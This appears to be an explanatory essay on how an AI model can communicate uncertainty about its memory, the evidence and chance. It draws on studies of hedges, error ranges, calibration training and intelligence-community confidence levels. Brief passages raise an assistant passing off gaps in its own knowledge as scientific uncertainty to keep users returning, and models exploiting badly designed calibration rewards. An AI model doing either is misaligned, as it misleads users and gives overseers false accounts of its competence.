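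Students noticed the difference when they could compare two speakers. In one of ten pairs, Colin says he is 70% sure he will win a poker tournament, and Shane thinks there is a 70% chance he will win. The students decided which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of everyone in the tournament. On average, they matched 7.8 of the ten pairs as the researchers had predicted, compared with 5 for random guessing. A patient reading an assistant's answer sees only one phrase, so the difference is probably harder to notice.

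The phrases also affected how people thought. When 374 people completed sentences beginning "I am 60% sure that" or "I think there is a 60% chance that", they chose more knowable events after "sure" than after "chance". In the last study, 299 students estimated the probability that a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. They had two clues: an impression of having seen him in it and how often he wears one. Students who filled in "I am __% sure" relied more on the impression, and those who filled in "there is a __% chance" relied more on Tom's habits. The average probability did not differ significantly between the two groups.

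These results suggest using "sure" for the assistant's memory and "chance" for the patient's outcome, as in "I'm 90% sure that half of the patients in the trials responded" and "if that's right, there's about a 50% chance that it will work for you, assuming the trials are reliable". "I'm 44% sure that it will work for you" would present doubt about the outcome as doubt about the assistant's memory. Saying "sure" may also change how people judge the speaker. In unpublished work that Ülkümen and colleagues describe, people gave forecasters who said "sure" more credit for being right and more blame for being wrong than they gave forecasters who stated the same probability as a chance.

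### "I am certain" and "it is certain"

In five studies, Løhre and Teigen (2016, *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*) compared "I am 70% certain" with impersonal versions such as "it is 70% certain" or "there is a 70% probability". Participants found the impersonal versions more objective and reliable, but less informative about the speaker's own views. On average, they needed a stated probability of 60% before they would advise a patient to take a new treatment, but about 69% when the speaker expressed personal certainty.

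Some of those comparisons changed "I" to "there is" and "certain" to "probability" at the same time, so they cannot show which change mattered. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, varied the two separately. They had 192 people rate eight sentences that each gave an 80% probability of rain tomorrow. One four-point scale ran from the speaker's own opinion to objective facts, calculation or consensus. Replacing "I" with "it is" or "there is" moved the rating 0.99 points toward the objective end, while replacing "sure" or "certain" with "chance" or "probability" made no significant difference.

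The other four-point scale measured whether the speaker seemed to be thinking about the current signs of rain or about how often it rains after such signs. The choice between "sure" and "chance" changed ratings by only 0.13 points, and the choice between "I" and "it" had no effect. Fox and Ülkümen designed this scale for the study and acknowledge that the idea is hard to explain to participants, which may have hidden a larger effect. Even so, readers seem much better at noticing whether a sentence is someone's opinion than whether it is about knowledge or chance.

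"There is an 80% chance" scored 3.01 for objectivity, compared with 1.81 for "I'd say there is an 80% chance". If an assistant working from memory tells the patient "there is a 44% chance that the drug will work", the patient may think the figure comes from a published calculation. Adding "I'd say" makes it clear that the estimate is the assistant's own.

However, speakers may have a reason to avoid the first person. In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, Løhre and Teigen (2020) report that people accept "it is uncertain" from a decision maker more readily than "I am uncertain". Løhre and Teigen (2023) suggest this is because personal uncertainty signals a lack of knowledge. People did accept personal uncertainty as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information. An assistant that says "I'm not sure, so I'll check the trial reports" might therefore lose less trust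 than one that says only "I'm not sure", although these experiments were about human decision makers.

### A medical AI that was right half the time

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in an AI's answers. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer unaided, and let them look up anything they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A". The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were right.

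One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, the researchers picked half of the answers at random and replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. The second group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the third saw general hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
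|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | Not asked |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not asked |

All four results for first-person hedges differ significantly from the results without hedges, and none of those for general hedges do. The people with no AI did best, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time. (They never saw its answers, so their 58.4% shows how often people would have agreed with it by coincidence.)

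The evidence that first-person hedges work and general ones don't is weak. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the AI. When they compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, agreement even fell more with a general hedge. It dropped significantly, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the drop with a first-person hedge, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. Both types significantly lowered people's confidence in the AI's answer and in their own.

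One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" makes people more careful with the AI in general, while "it's not clear" makes them doubt only the answer in front of them. People in the first-person group were right 75.7% of the time when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it didn't, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and the figures come from separate statistical models, so it is only a suggestion.

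### Whom readers blamed for the hedge

Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people in the hedged groups when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Most (102) said it couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found nothing, found conflicting sources or not understood what it found. Ten mentioned the difficulty of the question. A few suspected motives such as avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

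| Explanation for the hedge | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting or unreliable information, or a hard question | 41.3% | 51.5% |
| The AI's own limitations | 20.7% | 7.4% |

The wording made some difference to what people blamed for the uncertainty. With samples this small, the gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, but a gap as large as the one in the second row would be unusual by chance alone. Even among people who read "I'm not sure", twice as many blamed the information or the question as blamed the AI. An assistant may have to tell a patient directly when the problem is its own memory.

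When an assistant is unsure of its memory but says "it's not clear", readers are more likely to think the evidence itself is uncertain. The general hedges in this experiment were misleading in this way, because the researchers had checked several sources to make sure that every question had a correct answer. Few people in the general group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, and on average the group was more willing to use the AI than people who had read first-person hedges. A developer who trained an assistant to maximise return visits could therefore end up teaching it to present gaps in its own knowledge as uncertainty in the science.

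### What random hedges cannot show

The researchers assigned the hedges at random to measure the effect of the wording alone, so the hedges carried no information about whether an answer was right. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to an assistant that hedges mostly when it is wrong, or whether they would learn to rely on those hedges over time.

The benefit of random hedges also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. The table shows how often people gave the correct final answer.

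| AI's answer | No hedge on this answer | First-person hedge | No hedge on this answer | General hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and one on a right answer lowered it by 3.0. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and people react to its hedges in the same way. Adding first-person hedges at random would change their accuracy on the hedged answers by

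0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0 = −1.9 percentage points.

The same calculation for general hedges gives a loss of 9.0 points. For an AI that is right half the time, both types of hedge give a small gain. These figures are rough, but they show why a more accurate assistant needs to be more selective about hedging. Even when the AI hedged its wrong answers, people did worse than the group without an AI, who answered those questions correctly 64.7% of the time.

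The experiment also had no questions on which the evidence was weak or experts disagreed, so it can't show whether "it's not clear" helps readers when it is true. The participants answered set questions in a single session, and people may react differently when the symptoms are their own. The researchers collected the data in September 2023, and readers have had much more practice with chatbots since then.

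### Telling readers that scientists disagree

Researchers have studied reactions to doubt about the science for much longer, mostly with news articles. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications containing 68 experiments with 38,947 people. Gustafson and Rice sorted the messages into four types: gaps in knowledge, numerical ranges and probabilities, disagreement, and the general point that scientific knowledge may change.

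Disagreement had the worst results. Gustafson and Rice list 17 publications in which it had a negative effect and conclude that it never had a positive one. But their table contains a possible exception, a 2006 experiment in which people who read about disagreement over electromagnetic fields rated the state of scientific knowledge more highly.

A "negative effect" in this review means that readers believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. That isn't always harmful, because if scientists do disagree, a reader who concludes that they are less certain has understood the message. In seven of the 17 publications, the only negative effects in the table are that readers thought scientists were less certain or felt less certain themselves.

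The harm is clearer when the disagreement is exaggerated or invented. The review cites experiments by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues in which reports of uncertainty about vaccine safety made people doubt vaccines more and think that scientists were more divided. An assistant that reports a scientific dispute to cover a gap in its memory could have the same effect.

Readers' existing opinions also matter. In an experiment by Nan and Daily, reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less supportive. The same sentence from an assistant could therefore shift two patients' opinions in opposite directions.

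The review's categories don't quite match the kinds of uncertainty in the migraine example. "Disagreement" covers both experts who disagree and studies that conflict, so the results can't show whether readers react differently to the two. The numerical category includes both an error range around a measurement and a probability such as "a 65% chance", which could reflect either missing knowledge or chance.

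### Ranges and vague warnings

Gustafson and Rice found that numerical ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none, but their table again has an exception. In Johnson and Slovic's experiments on chemical hazards, giving a range made people trust the source more but think it had less expertise.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared ranges with vaguer warnings in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone rated their trust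 from 1 to 7.

| Information given | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either type of trust, while the verbal warning lowered both. The warning doesn't indicate how far off the number could be, so readers may imagine a larger error than the range would allow. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people found the number. Without any context, they may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide or narrow.

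People often missed weak hedges. Putting "estimated" or "around" before a figure did not make them see it as more uncertain than a plain figure. An assistant may write "an estimated 50% of patients responded" to signal uncertainty, but a patient may read it as simply 50%.

To combine their first four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues used a standard measure of effect size,

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

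where M₁ and M₂ are the average ratings with and without a statement of uncertainty, and s is the standard deviation of the ratings. For trust in the number, d was −0.15 for ranges and −0.55 for verbal warnings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.15 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the range would trust the number less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For the verbal warning, the figure is about 65%. Trust in the source hardly changed with a range (d = −0.03) and fell slightly with a verbal warning (d = −0.21).

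In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment on the BBC News website answered a short survey. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure more uncertain than those who saw only "3.9%", but both groups had about the same trust in the figure and in the statisticians.

### Whether error ranges do any harm

A newer review seems to contradict the claim that ranges do no harm. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged the results of 43 articles with a total of 62,895 people. It combined gaps in knowledge and the changing nature of science into one type of uncertainty.

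| Type of uncertainty | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and limits in knowledge | d = 0.09 | Not significant |
| Disagreement | Not significant | d = −0.12 |
| Imprecise measurement, including ranges | Not significant | d = −0.15 |

The two reviews agree that ranges do little damage to credibility. They differ on attitudes, meaning how favourably people view the message's subject. Guo and colleagues found a small negative effect, while Gustafson and Rice had found none.

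Part of the difference probably comes from the methods. Gustafson and Rice looked at which effects were significant in each publication, and small effects rarely are. If the true effect is −0.15, an experiment with 100 people in each of two groups has less than a one in five chance of finding a significant result, and it would need about 700 people per group for an 80% chance. A small but real effect can therefore look like a long series of null results until someone averages them.

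The reviews also classified some messages differently. Guo and colleagues put warnings such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower" in the same category as numerical ranges. Gustafson and Rice treated the verbal warnings in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues as gaps in knowledge, so the harm from those warnings didn't count against ranges. It is unclear how much this matters for the average effect on attitudes, since those experiments mainly measured trust. But the −0.15 doesn't reflect ranges alone, and it isn't a good reason to give the patient a vague warning instead of a range.

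A small loss of trust in a number may also be appropriate. If the migraine trials give a response rate of 50%, a patient should rely on that figure less when the confidence interval runs from 35% to 65% than when it runs from 47% to 53%. Few of these experiments can show whether readers' trust fell by the right amount, because they compared it with other readers' trust and not with how reliable the number was.

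The evidence on trust in the source is more consistent. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 reported null results. The results of the experiment by Kim and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Hedges made no significant difference to how trustworthy people thought the medical AI was, but people who read "I'm not sure" were less willing to use it.

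## Whether one overall probability would be enough

Separate statements about memory, evidence and chance make an answer longer, and readers often miss the differences between them. An assistant could avoid both problems by giving the migraine patient a single figure, 44%, that accounts for all three kinds of uncertainty. That figure is enough if the patient has to decide immediately and will never face the choice again.

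### The argument for a single figure

Suppose a response to the drug is worth 1 to the patient, and the side effects, cost and effort come to 0.42 whether or not the drug works. Taking the drug then makes sense if the probability of a response is above 42%, the break-even probability. At 44.4%, the expected gain over refusing the drug is 0.444 − 0.42 = 0.024. Treating the two possible response rates separately gives the same answer:

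0.72 × (0.50 − 0.42) + 0.28 × (0.30 − 0.42) = 0.0576 − 0.0336 = 0.024.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use a general version of this rule. If acting wrongly costs c₁ and wrongly holding back costs c₂, a person should act when the probability is at least

p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

A patient loses 0.42 by taking a drug that fails and forgoes 0.58 by refusing one that would have worked, so the break-even probability, p*, is 0.42. The patient needs only one probability to compare with p*. But p* depends on the losses, and an assistant usually doesn't know how much a patient minds the side effects. When Yamin and colleagues withheld one of the losses from a model, they counted its answer as correct only if it gave the probability, identified the missing loss and made no decision. Giving the patient a probability and letting them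 apply their own break-even point follows the same principle.

Many people would prefer a well-established 44% probability to a 44% that rests on doubtful trials. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, studied how national security professionals weigh this sort of difference. Under classical decision theory, the difference should not affect the choice, and Friedman and Zeckhauser write that most decision theorists regard the preference as misguided.

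The usual methods of scoring forecasts also support a single figure. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, a forecaster does best by stating its overall probability, and explaining where the doubt comes from earns nothing extra. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this into the training of a small Qwen model. Ordinary training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Their version also asks for a confidence q and gives the reward

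R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. Some other proper scoring rules would not ensure this. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows on practical datasets that models exploit some badly designed rewards of this general type.

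On questions that required combining several documents, the calibration error was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 after ordinary training, while accuracy was similar (62.1% and 63.0%). The researchers had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. A low q could therefore mean that evidence was missing or that the model had reasoned badly, and the reward is calculated the same way in either case. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their formulation does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

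### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

A calibrated figure is of little use if readers misunderstand the text around it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore judge a model by its readers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a doctor might read a clinical note by the model and then forecast the patient's diagnosis. One version of the condition is

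Pr(Y = y | f(x, z) gives y the probability β) = β,

where x is the question, z is the model's text, f(x, z) is the reader's forecast and Y is the right answer. This is ordinary calibration, applied to the reader's forecasts instead of the model's.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in two steps. They first had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged these into one paragraph that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly. In the second step, a reader used Llama's paragraph to answer a question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. The reward is −0.11 for a probability of 90%, −0.69 for 50% and −4.6 for 1%, so the model loses far more reward when its text makes a reader confident in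 a wrong answer than when it leaves the reader unsure. Other models played the reader during training because human forecasts would have been too expensive.

In tests with human readers and trivia questions, the method led to much better calibrated forecasts than training the same model only for factual accuracy, and the forecasts were at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, which patients and doctors would not do. Many of the model's confidence statements were plain percentages, so the study is weaker evidence about words such as "probably".

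Later work deals with the wording of hedges. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat a hedged sentence as a spread of probabilities because readers interpret it differently. They correct the average of that spread using data on whether the model's answers were right, then have another model rewrite the sentence with hedges that match the corrected average. They don't adjust the width of the spread because it has no correct value to aim for. The width measures how far readers agree about the wording, not the quality of the evidence. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, raise the separate problem that hedged answers are often hard to use in later tasks.

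Linguistic calibration favours a single figure only if the reader has a single question. If the question is "Will this patient respond?", any text that leads the reader to 44.4% earns the best expected reward. But the definition by Band and colleagues also applies to other questions. A reader might also want to forecast what response rate the trial reports give and what a large new trial would find. In the migraine example, the right probability that this rate is 50% is 0.9 for the reports and 0.72 for the new trial. A reader who knows only the 44.4% can't work out either probability, so training on all three questions would reward text that separates uncertainty about the assistant's memory, the trials and the patient's outcome.

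*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single probability pooled across people can leave out about their opinions. Half the viewers of a Van Gogh painting might feel content and the other half sad, or every viewer might be torn between the two. A model that learns from one viewer's answer at a time will predict 50/50 in both cases. The researchers instead had a model list the beliefs that viewers might hold, estimate how common each belief is and predict how its holders would answer. They scored these lists against the answers of many people. In tests on opinions, conversation safety and images, this method predicted the answers of particular groups better than models trained on the pooled probability did. An assistant could use a similar method to tell whether experts in a field are divided or all have the same doubts.

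### What it is worth to check first

The argument for a single figure assumes that the patient can only take the drug or refuse it. If they can check the assistant's memory first, they have a third option. With a probability of 0.9 the trial reports match the assistant's memory, the patient's chance of responding rises to 46%, and taking the drug gains 0.04. With a probability of 0.1 the memory was wrong, the chance falls to 30%, and the patient refuses the drug and gains nothing. The expected gain is

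0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.036.

Checking is therefore worth 0.036 − 0.024 = 0.012 to the patient, before subtracting the time it takes. If research could establish the true response rate before the patient decided, the expected gain would be 0.72 × 0.08 = 0.058. This assumes that waiting does no harm, although a patient who waited years for a trial would keep having migraines. A test that predicted each patient's response would raise the expected gain to 0.444 × 0.58 = 0.258, but no such test exists in the example, so the patient has to either take the drug without knowing whether it will work or refuse it.

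These values depend on where the doubt lies. The overall probability in every row of this table is 44.4%:

| Situation | Decide now | Read the trial reports first | Learn the true rate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The migraine example | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Excellent trials that the assistant half remembers | 0.024 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Doubtful trials that the assistant remembers perfectly | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.058 |
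| A true rate known to be 44.4% | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

In the second row, the assistant knows that the trials settled the true rate, but it gives a probability of 0.72 to 50% and 0.28 to 30%. In the third, the trials leave the true rate uncertain, with those same probabilities. A patient in the second situation should look up the trials, one in the third might ask whether better research is coming, and one in the fourth has no reason to delay. Someone who hears only "44%" cannot tell which situation they are in.

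One overall probability is sometimes enough. If the patient's break-even probability were 25%, they would take the drug whether the response rate was 50% or 30%, and if it were 55%, they would refuse it at either rate. Neither checking the assistant's memory nor doing more research could change those decisions. At 48%, checking the memory would be pointless because the patient's chance of responding would be only 46% even if the memory were confirmed, but learning the true rate would be worth 0.014. An assistant that knew a patient's break-even probability could therefore leave out any doubt that could not affect the decision. But it seldom knows this, and patients may not know it themselves until they have thought about the side effects.

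*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends using a model's confidence to decide which answers to verify. This works for confidence in a checkable fact, such as the number of the trigeminal nerve. An overall probability would work badly, because it would send people to check the drug with an established response rate of 44.4% as readily as the nerve. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly criticizes standard calibration scores for treating reducible and irreducible uncertainty alike, even though they call for different responses. It suggests looking things up when the model lacks knowledge and declining to answer when the uncertainty is irreducible. Declining suits an ambiguous question, the paper's main example of irreducible uncertainty, but a patient whose outcome depends on chance still needs to know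 the odds.

Governments face the same choice between acting and finding out more. Friedman and Zeckhauser use "responsiveness to new information" to mean how much further study could be expected to change a probability. In autumn 2010, US intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and he asked them to look for more evidence. By the following spring they had run out of practical ways to find more, and each week of delay raised the risk that the people in the compound would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty to change in those months, and that it decided the timing of the raid.

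They contrast this with a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. American analysts were more certain about al-Kibar than they later were about Abbottabad, but the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and the analysts could still learn more. President Bush decided not to strike, partly because he would lose little by waiting. Judged on probability alone, the case for a strike was stronger in Syria than in Abbottabad.

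### A thousand patients with the same answer

The argument also assumes that one person makes the choice once. But an assistant gives similar answers to many people, so an error in its memory or in the trials can affect all of them. If 1,000 migraine patients take the drug on its advice, either about 500 or about 300 will respond, not the expected 444.

With a break-even probability of 42%, 500 responders would mean a total gain of 80, and 300 would mean a total loss of 120. The expected total is 0.72 × 80 − 0.28 × 120 = 24. If the response rate were known to be 44.4%, the expected total would also be 24, but the actual total would usually fall between a loss of 7 and a gain of 55. A health service choosing a drug for a whole region would want to know which of these two situations it faced, particularly if a large loss would be hard to reverse.

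The mixture of 500 and 300 also gives the health service a reason to look at early results. Suppose it treats 100 patients first and continues only if more than 40 of them respond. It would continue about 97% of the time if the true rate is 50%, and about 1% of the time if the true rate is 30%. The expected total gain rises from 24 to about 52, because the service nearly always stops early if the rate is 30%. If it already knew that the rate was 44.4%, it would learn nothing about the next 900 patients from the first 100 results.

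Checking the assistant's memory also becomes more valuable when many people rely on the same answer. The check is worth 0.012 to one patient but 12 to a group of 1,000, and one person can do it for everyone. A developer or health service may therefore have good reason to verify an answer even when no single patient does.

Expected utility still applies in all these cases, as a defender of single figures could point out. The health service can work out a probability for each possible number of responders, and the patient can treat "check first" as another option with its own expected gain. But neither can do this from 44.4% alone. They need the 0.9, the 0.8 and the two possible response rates. Proper scoring rules don't favour the single figure here either. Anyone who took 44.4% as the established rate and forecast between 410 and 480 responders would score very badly, while a forecast that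 put 0.72 on about 500 and 0.28 on about 300 would do well.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Separate statements have practical drawbacks, and American intelligence agencies have long experience with them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, sets the rules for their reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under these rules, analysts should indicate both how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgement. They express likelihood in seven ranges, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Like the IPCC's two scales, this keeps the probability separate from the quality of the evidence.

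Under the directive, a report that uses a confidence level, such as "high confidence", "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. An analyst may give both in separate sentences, as in "The group will probably attack. We have moderate confidence in this judgement", but may not write "We have moderate confidence that the group will probably attack." The directive also tells analysts to note what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new information would change it.

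A paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request, describes how badly reporting both likelihood and confidence has worked. Senior officials' questions showed that they were confused when the two appeared in one sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, told the writers of the President's Daily Brief to put them in separate statements, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to all the agencies. The paper, which covers events up to April 2019, found that the confusion continued. The agencies still disagreed about what the confidence levels meant, and most reports seemed to settle on "moderate". The paper's four options are to improve the guidance, rebuild the levels on a sounder basis, replace them, or do nothing.

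This is a serious warning for anyone who wants an assistant to add "moderate confidence" to its answers. But the agencies' failure does not show that readers are better off with one number. Much of the trouble came from the confidence levels, which combined the quality of the sources, the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception in a single word. One analyst quoted in the paper thought the agencies were trying to express on one scale ideas "that require at least two scales". Likelihood terms can also mislead. On the directive's scale, the migraine patient's 44.4% is "unlikely", but checking the assistant's memory could raise it to 46%, a "roughly even chance".

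Plain descriptions seem to work better. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals three invented decisions, including a raid to rescue hostages who might be in a rebel compound. Each description included a probability, such as 60% or 75%, and three points in ordinary words: whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, how far they disagreed, and whether more investigation could substantially change their assessment. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied each point separately and report that each had its own influence on how the professionals judged the decisions. In a second experiment, people without special training could consistently tell the three ideas apart when making their own political forecasts.

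These experiments show that people notice such information and can use it, but they don't show that it improves decisions. The participants also read short, tidy descriptions and had nothing at stake. Still, the results suggest that an assistant could avoid the agencies' problem by giving the patient a probability and a way to check it, without a scale of confidence levels. For example, it could say, "About 44%, but I'm working from memory, so please check the trial reports."

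### When confidence and evidence coincide

Another objection is that doubt about the assistant and doubt about the evidence are not separate. If an assistant has read every trial and weighs them properly, its confidence that half of patients respond measures how well the trials support that claim. In the migraine example, once the assistant reads the reports and finds that they match its memory, its confidence in its memory rises from 0.9 to 1. Its confidence that the true rate is 50% then rises from 0.72 to 0.8, the figure for the evidence.

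The objection is right only if the assistant has all the available evidence, reads it correctly and gives each study the right weight. An assistant working from memory doesn't have all the evidence, and the models in the biology tests by Igoe and colleagues gave each result too much weight when updating their estimates. The claim must also be about the drug's response rate. Even a perfectly informed assistant would be only 46% confident that this patient will respond, and most of that doubt would be due to chance.

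"Evidence strength" must also mean a probability here, not a grade for the studies. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of an analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning at 50%, either after a rigorous study or while knowing nothing about the race. Anyone deciding whether to commission a poll would need to know which was the case.

The paper from the National Intelligence University takes nearly the opposite view. It calls probability and confidence "separate but not separable", and its example of nonsense is a report that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, with low confidence in that judgement. But the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush something very similar about al-Kibar. By his own account, he had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme ("Of course it is"), but he could give that assessment only with low confidence because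 the agency hadn't found the rest of the programme. Hayden contradicted himself if "confidence" means how sure the analyst is, but not if it means how much direct evidence the analyst has.

Bush cited the low confidence as a reason not to strike. Under strict expected utility reasoning, this looks like a mistake because Hayden's probability was high. Friedman and Zeckhauser defend paying attention to the evidence on ethical grounds, since many people think it wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete justification. Doctors who recommend a treatment with serious side effects are in a similar position, because they may have to show a patient the evidence for the recommendation, which a probability alone does not provide.

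An assistant that has just read the trial reports comes closest to the well-informed reasoner in the objection. It no longer needs to warn separately that its memory may be wrong, although it may still have misread a report or missed a trial. It should say which reports it has read, because readers can't tell from "I'm 80% sure that half of patients respond" whether it has just read the trials or is relying on memory.

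## What must stay the same for experts and novices, and what can be simplified

Suppose a migraine patient brings a printout of the assistant's answer to an appointment, and the neurologist has already asked the same assistant about the same drug. The neurologist's answer may be longer and more technical, but both answers should agree on how well the drug works and how far to trust the trials. If the assistant had the same information both times but called the trials sound in one answer and doubtful in the other, it misled at least one reader.

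### The argument for fixed levels

The argument for telling everyone the same thing about each kind of uncertainty has three premises:

1. Evidence strength, expert agreement and outcome chance do not depend on who is asking.
2. The model's confidence in a given claim depends on the question and the information it has, not on who will read the answer.
3. An answer should not leave two readers with conflicting beliefs about the same claim.

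If all three are true, the assistant should report the same levels to everyone, but it can vary the detail, vocabulary and order.

The flaws in the trials and the range of opinion among neurologists are the same whether a neurologist or a patient asks. But a patient's expectations may affect how well a treatment works. Suppose a patient who hears a probability p then has a chance of 0.40 + 0.1p of responding (the numbers are invented). Telling the patient 80% would raise the chance to only 48%, far below the stated figure. The only figure that is still true after the patient hears it is 44.4%, the solution of p = 0.40 + 0.1p. A doctor might think that the extra 3.6 percentage points justify exaggerating, but they wouldn't be evidence that the 80% is true.

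The assistant's memory of the trials should be equally reliable for both readers, although real models may not work this way. A technical question might steer a model towards the technical text in its training data and help it recall the right figure. Its confidence would then rightly be higher when the neurologist asks, but the patient would be getting a worse answer than the model could give. It would be better to work out the levels the same way for everyone, looking up the trials if possible, and to consider the reader only when writing the answer.

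People who already know different things can also draw different conclusions from the same answer. A neurologist who has noticed a flaw in the trials might reduce the 0.8 to 0.5, which lowers the overall probability to 39%, while the patient stays at 44%. The assistant did not cause that disagreement, so it does not violate the third premise. The assistant would be at fault if it had told the neurologist 0.5 and the patient 0.8 from the same information.

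Another practical reason to keep the levels fixed is that an assistant usually can't verify who it is talking to. If it were franker about the figures with doctors than with patients, patients would have a reason to pose as doctors, and those who described themselves honestly would be worse informed.

### When the expert brings new facts

Experts often supply information that should change the answer. Suppose the neurologist mentions that her patient carries the genetic variant from the earlier example, which raises the response rate from 50% to 80%. The assistant should then give a higher chance of response, because the question is now about carriers. It should do the same if the patient reports the test result. A developer can check this by swapping the job titles and keeping the facts the same. The levels should not change.

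OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a similar example about sport. A user asks for the roster of "the Giants", a name that several teams share. If the assistant has a stored note that the user supports the San Francisco baseball team, it can answer about that team. Otherwise it should ask which team the user means. The user's background helps the assistant identify the question but doesn't change who plays for the team.

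A neurologist and a patient may also want different quantities. If 50% of patients respond to the drug and 25% respond to a placebo, the neurologist may ask how much the drug adds, which is 25 percentage points. The patient wants to know how many people get better on the drug, which is half. Both answers are right, but the AI has to say what each one measures, or the two readers will think the answers contradict each other.

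A user's expertise can also matter because what users tell the assistant is evidence. Suppose the assistant remembers that a trial report gives a response rate of 50%, with odds of 9 to 1 that its memory is right, and a user then says the same. If the user is a neurologist, who is 99 times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, the odds rise to 891 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If the user is a patient who has skimmed a leaflet and is only four times as likely to say it if it is true, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or 97.3%.

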